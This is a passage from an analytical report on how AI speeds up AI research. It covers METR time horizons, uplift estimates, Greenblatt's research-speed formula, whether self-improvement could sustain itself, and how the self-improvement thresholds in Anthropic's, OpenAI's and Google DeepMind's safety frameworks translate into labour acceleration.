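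Most jobs also include much work unlike METR's tasks. People work with colleagues, draw on what they know about a project, and pursue goals that no program can score. METR rates its tasks on 16 factors that make real work messy, such as competition with others or mistakes that can't be undone. The average task has 3.2 of these factors, and none has more than eight. According to Witkin, no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

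### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption. They used item-response theory, which was developed for exams and estimates question difficulty and student ability together.

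They found that tasks get harder fairly steadily as the time they take humans increases, except between about two and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely changes. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold.

On all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian compared, the new curves predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis better than the best of METR's simpler curves. The largest changes were for six older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they see no reason why difficulty must keep rising steadily on tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty levels off again between, say, two days and two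 weeks, a small improvement in the AI could increase its horizon fivefold.

Their analysis also suggests that extra copies of an AI help less than they would if attempts at a task were independent. The AI got the same result on every attempt for 83% of the tasks, compared with about 60% expected under independence. If an employer runs three copies on a task with a 50% average success rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is therefore lower than the 87.5% that independence would give, because copies often fail on the same tasks.

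### From task length to a share of the work

As a toy example of how a longer horizon might affect the amount of work left to people, suppose an AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, and that the number of tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−c). Doubling the horizon then reduces the number of tasks beyond it to 2^(−c) of what it was. The hours of work in those tasks fall only to 2^(1−c) of what they were, because the tasks that remain are the longest ones.

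*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two values of c, one from METR's tasks longer than four hours and the other from GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations.

| Tasks used to estimate c | c | Tasks left after a doubling | Hours left after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | 1.74 | 30% | 60% |
| GDPval | 1.34 | 40% | 79% |

With GDPval's value, doubling the time horizon would let AI take over most of the tasks people still did, but only about a fifth of the hours.

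Tadepalli's own calculation is more favourable to AI because he fits the power law directly to hours of work. His exponent for METR's tasks is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining hours and leaves 40% to people. Fitting by number of tasks gives an exponent of 1.74, but under a true power law the two exponents would differ by exactly one. They probably conflict because no task in his sample has a measured length above 18.5 hours. Longer tasks would add many hours beyond the horizon, so the 40% figure may be too low.

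The estimate also rests on only 15 tasks. If Tadepalli includes tasks of one to four hours, the exponent falls to 0.52, and a doubling leaves 70% of the hours. If he uses the issues from METR's early-2025 trial, it rises to 1.87, and a doubling leaves 27%.

Tadepalli combines the 1.31 figure with METR's finding that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the share of research work that only people can do would shrink by about 92% in a year. This is a strong claim to base on a 50% horizon, because an AI fails half the time on tasks of that length. Tadepalli answers that he needs only the growth rate, which is the same for 50% and 80% horizons. His assumption that an AI can do every task up to some length is harder to defend, because GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon.

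To get from a share of work to a headcount, his model also needs the amount of AI labour available. Let α be the share of research work that AI can do, L the number of human researchers, and X the AI labour, measured in researchers. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the company achieves as much as

1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

researchers without AI, as long as there is enough AI labour for the tasks it can do. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and AI can do half of the work. With AI labour worth 10,000 researchers, it achieves as much as about 3,600 researchers. If the horizon doubles and the share left to people falls from 50% to 20%, this rises to about 9,600.

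With AI labour worth only 1,000 researchers, the company achieves as much as 2,000 researchers would, both before and after the doubling. The AI can now do more kinds of work, but the company can't run enough copies, so people still do some of the tasks that AI could do. A longer horizon therefore raises the headcount equivalent only if enough copies are available.

For this reason, Tadepalli separates capability, the share of tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much AI labour a given amount of computing provides. He asks whether AI research could keep accelerating without more staff or computers. In his simulations, capability grew fast enough in 85% of cases and efficiency in 56%, but both did in only 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of this happening. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments.

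### Horizons compared with uplift

The table lists METR's time horizons alongside uplift estimates from the same periods. The estimates cover different people and kinds of uplift, so only the broad pattern is informative.

| Period | Model and 50% horizon | Estimate of uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 50 minutes | 0.84x, measured in METR's trial |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, about 5 hours | 1.3x, Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic |
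| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours | 2x, median answer of 16 Anthropic staff |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours | 1.55x, Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic; about 4x, staff's own answers |

When AI time horizons were near an hour, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. Horizons then grew about twentyfold in little more than a year, but Greenblatt's guess for the speedup at Anthropic was only 1.55x, and Kwa's central estimate for the company's researchers was only 2.5x.

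Greenblatt had expected time horizons and speedups to match more closely. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he guessed that an AI that accelerates research labour 3x would be roughly a 4-hour AGI in Ngo's sense, and that one that accelerates it 10x would be a 2-day AGI. He put three question marks after each figure. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.5's time horizon passed four hours and Mythos Preview's reached 16 hours, or two working days, but his later guesses for the acceleration were far below 3x and 10x.

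This doesn't quite refute his original guess, because a t-AGI has to beat experts on most cognitive tasks, and METR tests mainly software tasks. METR also bases its hours on how long the work takes contractors who don't know the code. If a company's own engineers are five times as fast, a task that takes them four hours would count as 20 hours on METR's scale, which is more than METR can reliably measure with its tasks.

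Greenblatt also had two objections to using t-AGI as a scale. He wasn't confident that task length would be the key variable, and he didn't know what different levels of t-AGI would look like or how anyone could measure them, even in principle. METR has since shown how to measure a version of t-AGI for software. But time horizons are only weakly related to uplift, which supports his first objection, because people's speed also depends on how well AI handles messy work and how much its output needs checking.

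Some self-reported figures exceed 3x, including the 12x from Anthropic's staff in October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because one person's gain is not the same as a speedup of the whole company.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this partly by task length, as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities.

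OpenAI's definition of an automated intern describes a kind of task, not a headcount, though the title suggests one. A human intern is one person working fixed hours, while the automated intern could run as a single copy or as thousands. Its value would depend on how many well-defined tasks OpenAI has and how much direction each one needs. Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Agents in METR's tests get no such help, so a task length from inside OpenAI is not directly comparable with METR's time horizon.

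Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart is misleading about real work. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmarks, which favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Another possible cause is that OpenAI's staff gave their agents harder tasks as the agents improved. This would lower the success rate at any given length, making the horizon appear to grow more slowly than the agents' real abilities.

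## From faster staff to faster AI progress

Speedups, headcounts and time horizons all describe work, whereas safety policies and forecasts usually concern how fast AI itself improves. If everyone at an AI company worked four times as fast, its AI would improve less than four times as fast, because the staff would still share the same chips for their experiments, and because part of the gain from one model to the next comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't make larger.

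### Greenblatt's formula

Greenblatt estimates both effects in an appendix to the Redwood Research post on Mythos Preview. He assumes that if a company's staff worked X times as fast and it also had X times as much compute for experiments, its research would go X times as fast. If only the staff speed up, research gains less. He describes this with a Cobb-Douglas function:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

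Here labour is the serial labour acceleration, and compute is the amount available for experiments relative to what the company has now. Quadrupling labour with the same compute multiplies research speed by 4^0.55, or about 2.1.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms, which come from research, and one third to larger training runs. Only the first part speeds up, so overall progress goes

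2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3

times as fast, or about 1.75x. For overall progress to double, research would have to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes a serial labour acceleration of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3x. At Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55x for Anthropic's staff, overall progress would be only 18% faster.

These figures describe the immediate effect and don't account for further improvements getting harder to find. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30x. He is also unsure of the exponents, and finds both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour.

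| Exponent on labour | Research speed with 4x labour | Overall progress with 4x labour | Labour acceleration that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.35x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.65x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

The exponent hardly matters while uplift is small. At an uplift of 1.55x, overall progress is between 9% and 24% faster across this range of exponents. But the uplift needed to double the rate of progress varies almost sixfold across the same range. It also depends on how much progress comes from algorithms. If they supply half of it instead of two thirds, doubling the rate requires an uplift of 7.4x at an exponent of 0.55.

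Another way to estimate the exponent is from a company's budget. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a company that spends well buys each input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much as the last dollar spent on any other. Each input's share of spending then shows how strongly research responds to it. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one third on labour, doubling overall progress would take an acceleration of about 16x.

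However, companies pay for more staff rather than faster staff. Suppose doubling the headcount is worth only a 1.3x speedup, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.4 for converting people into speed. Salaries would then make up about a third of a well-spent budget even if Greenblatt's 0.55 is right. The budget data are therefore consistent with his formula but don't confirm it.

The choice of a Cobb-Douglas function matters more for large speedups, because the function allows labour to make up for scarce compute without limit. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 instead of one, and small speedups had the same effect as before, research speed would be 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45). Four times the labour would then make research 1.7 times as fast, and infinitely fast staff would make it only 2.2 times as fast. Overall progress would be at most about 1.8 times as fast.

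Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt to measure this elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. They suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

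### How much uplift would double the pace

Published answers to this question range from about 3.5x to perhaps 40x.

| Source | What doubles | Uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | AI research alone | 3.5x |
| Greenblatt | Overall AI progress | 5.3x |
| AI Futures Project's model, on Greenblatt's reading | Overall AI progress | About 8x |
| Anthropic | Overall AI progress | About ten times the uplift it observes |

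The first two differ only because they count different things as progress. Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponents, but he asks when research alone would go twice as fast, so he leaves out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. The 2.83x uplift that he infers from Anthropic's code output under Cobb-Douglas would make research 1.77 times as fast and, by Greenblatt's formula, overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

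Greenblatt describes his formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, but their constants differ. His formula would give a requirement of 8x if the exponent on labour were 0.44, or if algorithms supplied 47% of progress. Both values are close enough to his own that the evidence can't rule them out.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed uplift is the 4x from its staff survey, doubling progress would take about 40x. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this estimate if Anthropic means something like serial labour acceleration. His formula gives more than 5x overall progress for 40x labour, although 40x is outside the range for which he trusts the formula. For 40x labour to only double progress, the exponent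 would have to be about 0.25, which is lower than any value he considers plausible.

Greenblatt sees two possible explanations. Anthropic may have its own model of how labour affects progress, in which case he thinks it should publish the model or let outsiders review it privately. Or Anthropic may mean only that progress would double when staff answered "40x" to the same loosely defined survey question. That could be compatible with his 5.3x if people's answers greatly exceed the true acceleration.

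All four answers hold compute fixed, but companies keep buying chips. Kwa notes that compute is currently tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, annually. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, research would go 5.1 times as fast. AI's help with labour would account for only a factor of two. A company could therefore stay below a threshold for AI-driven acceleration even as its research sped up by much more.

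### The slow corporations

A company that had fully automated its research would have far more labour than Greenblatt's formula can handle. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach this case by first imagining a company with far less labour than usual. They compare three companies that use the same total compute, measured in Nvidia H100 chips.

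| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | None above the median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's leading companies after rapid hiring | All world-class |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

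NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company but with 200,000 AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in each calendar year.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp therefore speeds up algorithmic progress at least tenfold. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies working time by the same factor and headcount by a factor ten times larger, so he expects at least a similar gain, with a best guess of 20x.

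Anyone who believes that limited compute would keep AutomatedCorp's gain small should, by the same reasoning, expect SlowCorp to nearly match NormalCorp. Greenblatt finds that implausible. But the argument doesn't show which belief to give up, and someone confident that SlowCorp would do well could use it to conclude that automation would change little.

His later formula gives a similar result if stretched this far. Suppose having 50 times as many people gives a 3.2x speedup (an exponent of 0.3). Multiplying this by the 50x speed gives AutomatedCorp a labour acceleration of about 160x, and 160^0.55 is about 16. Its better staff would add to this.

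The thought experiment assumes that AutomatedCorp can't spend five of its 50 years on a single training job, because its computers don't actually run for that long. It also assumes that the AI researchers think differently enough from one another not to miss the best ideas. Even with these assumptions, the two steps might differ in several ways.

Large workforces waste more effort, so adding people helps less than removing them hurts. Greenblatt therefore compares a 50x increase in staff with a 5x decrease. The increase would speed up progress by about the same factor as the decrease would slow it down if the exponent for adding people were 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 staff and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000.

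A week may also be too short for people to start a project and get used to it, in which case SlowCorp would do worse than its share of working time suggests. One could instead give its staff two weeks with the same total compute. Greenblatt adds that 50 years may be more than 50 times as useful as one year, but he expects this effect to be smaller than the loss at SlowCorp.

The changes in staff quality are asymmetric. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, who may matter most, while AutomatedCorp gains many more people as good as NormalCorp's best. A symmetrical version would give AutomatedCorp some researchers far better than any human. Greenblatt avoided this because he wanted to keep the comparison within the human range.

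The most serious objection is that AI companies may have already balanced their spending on staff and chips, in which case taking labour away could slow progress a lot while adding more would help little. Similarly, a farmer who loses almost all of his water grows much less wheat, but one who gets 100 times as much water on the same land gains little. Greenblatt replies that the compute used in AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 without either labour or compute becoming a hard limit. He also points out that companies can't just buy faster or much better employees, so they don't necessarily have the ideal amount of labour.

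A commenter answered that research methods had years to adapt to that growth in compute. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and no methods designed for such a ratio. It also can't complete a normal training run, which takes longer than a week. The fair comparison would be with a SlowCorp in a world where AI research had always been done under these limits, and the commenter could not guess how well that company would do. This weakens the tenfold estimate considerably, because much of SlowCorp's disadvantage may come from the sudden change. AutomatedCorp would also face a sudden change, but its researchers would have decades of working time to develop new methods.

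Finally, today's researchers may already get nearly as much from their compute as anyone could. Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times slower than people and have no researchers better than our median. They could use the same argument to conclude that working at human speed would hardly help them, and by his estimate they would be wrong. He accepts that returns must diminish eventually but sees no reason for this to start at exactly the human level. Settling the question would require experiments that vary the amount of labour.

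If automation sped up algorithmic progress more than 20-fold, Greenblatt would expect at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in the following year. This assumes that the company pushes ahead without outside obstacles and that such AI arrives before 2032, while compute is still growing quickly. Progress could still fall short if finding new ideas became harder more quickly than better AI made research easier.

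### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues examine this race between better AI and harder problems. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI systems speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because each improvement might make the next one too hard to find.

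In their main calculation, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than one:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by one per cent;
- the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by one per cent.

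For the first quantity, they estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, meaning a given capability takes a third as much compute to train. Staff and chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about one. With a return of one, a company whose algorithms have become three times as efficient needs three times the research effort to keep improving them at the same pace.

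They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Algorithms that are three times as efficient add about seven points to a model's score. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if seven extra points roughly triple research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for acceleration to sustain itself, switching models would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

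Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. If uplift has since risen to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported, each point has added about 9%. Seven points would then multiply research effort by only about 1.85, less than the required threefold increase, so progress would slow unless the company added staff or chips.

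The 9% is probably too high as an average for this period. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely an overestimate, and they note that research productivity rises by less than staff uplift because labour is only one input. With Greenblatt's exponent, a 4x labour acceleration multiplies research effort by 2.15, or 5% per point. With his guess of a 1.55x labour acceleration, research effort rises by only 1.5% per point.

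The condition depends on the gain from the next point, which may be larger than the average if gains have risen recently. If research productivity had doubled over the last four of the 16 points, the current gain would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain has been increasing, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

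The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7% per point, below the 9%. But if research effort is growing faster than they assumed, the return is lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

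In a separate note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also begin and then stall. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that each take half of the compute, and AI helps researchers improve only one of them. Even if that step became 100 times as efficient, training would still take just over half as much compute as before. Some algorithms are close to a natural limit. If a program already uses chips at 50% of their capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Other improvements help only in larger training runs, so a company that could not buy more chips would gain little from discovering them.

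AI may also become much better at AI research without improving as much elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, because it is easy to check whether an algorithm runs faster, while much other work is harder to score. In that case, AI research could speed up for a time with little effect on the wider economy.

Another feedback loop runs through revenue. Better models bring in more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve the next models. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not. But it is slower, and local opposition or shortages of power or capital could interrupt it. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.

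*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above one, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The pace of progress alone can't show whether the acceleration would sustain itself. The number could pass one before anyone saw AI progress speed up, and progress could be rapid while the number was below one, for instance because companies were buying many more chips.

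### Anthropic's doubling of the pace

AI companies publish safety frameworks listing which capabilities require stronger safeguards. Several frameworks express their thresholds for AI research as speedups or headcounts.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets one threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Version 3.0, from February 2026, described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole.

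The clarification makes the threshold much higher. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 31%, while doubling overall progress would take his 5.3x acceleration. Kwa compares his own lower figure of 3.5x directly with Anthropic's threshold, even though his figure covers research alone.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the first threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with version 3.0.

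In the April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that it was well short of a sustained doubling attributable to AI. It reached the same conclusion in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Even if the 4x from the staff survey were a true serial labour acceleration, overall progress would be only 1.75 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. The conclusion for Mythos Preview would still hold, but by a much smaller margin than Anthropic's "order of magnitude" implies.

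Greenblatt also objects to Anthropic's argument in that card that if AI had helped to make Mythos Preview better than past trends predicted, the credit would belong to the earlier models its developers had used, not to Mythos Preview itself. He replies that if weaker models had already sped up research noticeably, a stronger model should speed it up even more.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

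OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High only after sufficiently reducing the associated risks, and at Critical it requires safeguards even during development. Mantic's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* reports that under version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, a model reaches High when it helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. The baseline is what those researchers could do in 2024.

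This is a headcount measure. If the assistants were as useful as the average researcher, reaching High would be equivalent to doubling the research staff. With an exponent of 0.5 for additional people, that equals a 1.4x serial labour acceleration and would make overall progress about 14% faster. Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic with Mythos Preview is already above 1.4x. A company could therefore reach High long before it reached Anthropic's threshold.

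A model can reach Critical by meeting either of two tests, which OpenAI calls leading and lagging indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The table converts these levels and Anthropic's threshold into serial labour acceleration using Greenblatt's formula.

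| Threshold | What it requires | Approximate labour acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An engineer's help for every researcher | 1.4x to 2x |
| Anthropic | Overall progress twice as fast | 5.3x |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | A generational improvement in a fifth of the time | 19x to 34x |

The lower figure for High assumes an exponent of 0.5 for additional people, and the higher one assumes no loss from adding them. For Critical, 19x is enough if a new generation comes entirely from research, while 34x is needed if a third of the improvement depends on larger training runs that don't speed up. The 34x figure is slightly outside the formula's range.

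*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the lagging indicator is too permissive, since it uses a fivefold speedup where Anthropic uses a twofold one. By the time OpenAI could confirm three months at the fivefold pace, it would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months count as several, and that the company certifies its own results. In the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator.

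The post suggests that OpenAI should instead halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body evaluating. This would remove the vague terms, but METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. And because horizons have been only loosely related to uplift so far, a two-month horizon might come well before or after a fivefold acceleration.

The first models that OpenAI assessed under version 2 were o3 and o4-mini, and it determined that neither reached High in self-improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, designates Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without guidance at each step. This designation does not concern how much Astra speeds up AI research.

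Some of OpenAI's own data look relevant to the High level, but they measure how much work agents do, not how much that work is worth. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If each agent-workday were worth a day of a good engineer's time, every researcher would have had the equivalent of three assistants, well above the High level. However, people still have to direct and correct the agents. To apply its own threshold, OpenAI would need to estimate how many engineers would have helped its researchers as much as the agents did.

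### Google DeepMind's levels and OpenAI's new proposal

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels at the minimum capabilities needed to cause such harm. For AI research, these levels mark the point at which a model's abilities could reduce society's capacity to manage the risks of AI. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but less severe risks and combined AI research and misalignment into one category.

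Measured uplift can serve as direct evidence under this framework. Google DeepMind can judge how close a model is to these levels partly by how much AI has sped up its own research, because it doesn't expect any outside group to put much more effort into AI research than it does. When it assesses misuse risk, by contrast, it has to allow for outsiders who may put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company requires deployment safeguards for external release and high-risk internal use, but not for further development.

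This makes the decision depend on internal estimates that outsiders can't check. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes it as an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

OpenAI's thresholds may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework after Astra neared the critical level for cybersecurity. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers agree on capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026).

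OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing these thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Unlike uplift, it doesn't require anyone to imagine a company without AI, and developers could compare it across models if they agreed on a test text. But it doesn't show how much a model speeds up research. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly if, for example, only one had learned to run experiments.

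## Forecasting with uplift instead of time horizons

The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading AI company will have an Automated Coder, meaning AI that the company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Until August 2026, the project did this by extrapolating METR's time horizons. It then added two methods, one that extrapolates the leading company's revenue and one that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* why they now give uplift the most weight.

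### How long a horizon is long enough?

A forecaster who uses time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder milestone will be reached has to decide what horizon an Automated Coder would have. Nobody knows, and the AI Futures Project isn't sure that any finite horizon would be enough. Suppose the best current model has a horizon of 16 hours, and the best horizon doubles every four months. If the milestone requires a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), it is seven doublings, or 2.3 years, away. If it requires 100 working years, it is 4.5 years away.

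Forecasters also strongly disagree about how much the trend will bend upwards as effective compute grows. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, a horizon of 100 working years would be about 2.5 years away instead of 4.5.

The project considers the uplift at the milestone much less uncertain. Its two estimates are 20x and 32x, and the choice between them moves the date by less than four months at the growth rate assumed by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors. The project expects uplift to bend upwards somewhat too, but thinks this matters far less than it does for horizons. It concedes that horizons are easier to measure, since METR can run each new model on a fixed set of tasks.

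### Why the forecast subtracts one

AI that doesn't help at all has an uplift of 1x, so the benefit of AI is its uplift minus one. If uplift doubled every five months and stood at 2x today, it would have been 1x five months ago and 0.5x ten months ago, which would mean that AI was then halving engineers' speed. If the benefit doubles every five months instead, the earlier values are 1.5x and 1.25x, and they approach 1x without falling below it. The next values, at five-month intervals, are 3x, 5x, 9x and 17x.

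The simple version of the forecast needs only three numbers:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x now and 20x at the Automated Coder milestone, with the benefit (uplift minus 1) doubling every five months. The benefit then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. The Automated Coder would therefore arrive around May 2028. The table shows how this date changes with each estimate.

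| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at the milestone | Doublings | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 21 months |
| 1.5x | 5 months | 20x | 5.25 | 26 months |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | 44 months |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | 13 months |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 15 months |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 4.95 | 25 months |

The present uplift matters most if it is close to one, because 1.04x and 1.5x are several doublings apart even though an engineer might barely notice the difference. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, from METR's late-2025 trial, as something like a lower bound. He also considers the 4x from Anthropic's staff survey and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all AI R&D labour. He presumes the figure for coding alone would be higher than Greenblatt's.

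### A doubling time from two surveys

The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The benefit (uplift minus 1) rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months.

The AI Futures Project corrects this because Mythos Preview was more capable than Anthropic's long-term trend predicted. It dates the model to when the trend would have predicted it, which in effect stretches the seven months between the surveys to about twelve and a half and raises the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose subjective sense is that uplift grows more slowly.

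Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this shouldn't change the growth rate much unless the bias has grown. That is correct if people exaggerate the benefit by a constant factor. If they always report three times the true benefit, the true uplifts were 1.08x and 2x, and the benefit still grew 12-fold. But people may exaggerate the whole speedup by a constant factor. If they report 1.2 times the true speedup, the true uplifts were 1.04x and 3.3x, and the benefit grew 56-fold. If they report 1.5 times the true speedup, as developers did in METR's early-2025 trial, the first uplift was actually a slowdown, so the benefit has no doubling time.

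The two surveys also covered different people. The 1.25x is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x is the geometric mean for about 130 technical staff. This difference in respondents could matter more than the change from a median to a geometric mean, which probably matters little because Anthropic later gave a median of about 4x for its March poll. In August 2025, a month before the first survey, 132 Anthropic employees had reported an uplift of 1.5x, a gain of 50% rather than 25%. Starting from 1.5x, the doubling time before any correction would be 2.7 months instead of two.

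Rewording the question could have a similar effect. In METR's survey of technical workers, median answers to differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. The benefit is two and a half times as large at 2x as at 1.4x, and it would take more than six months to grow that much at Kokotajlo's growth rate.

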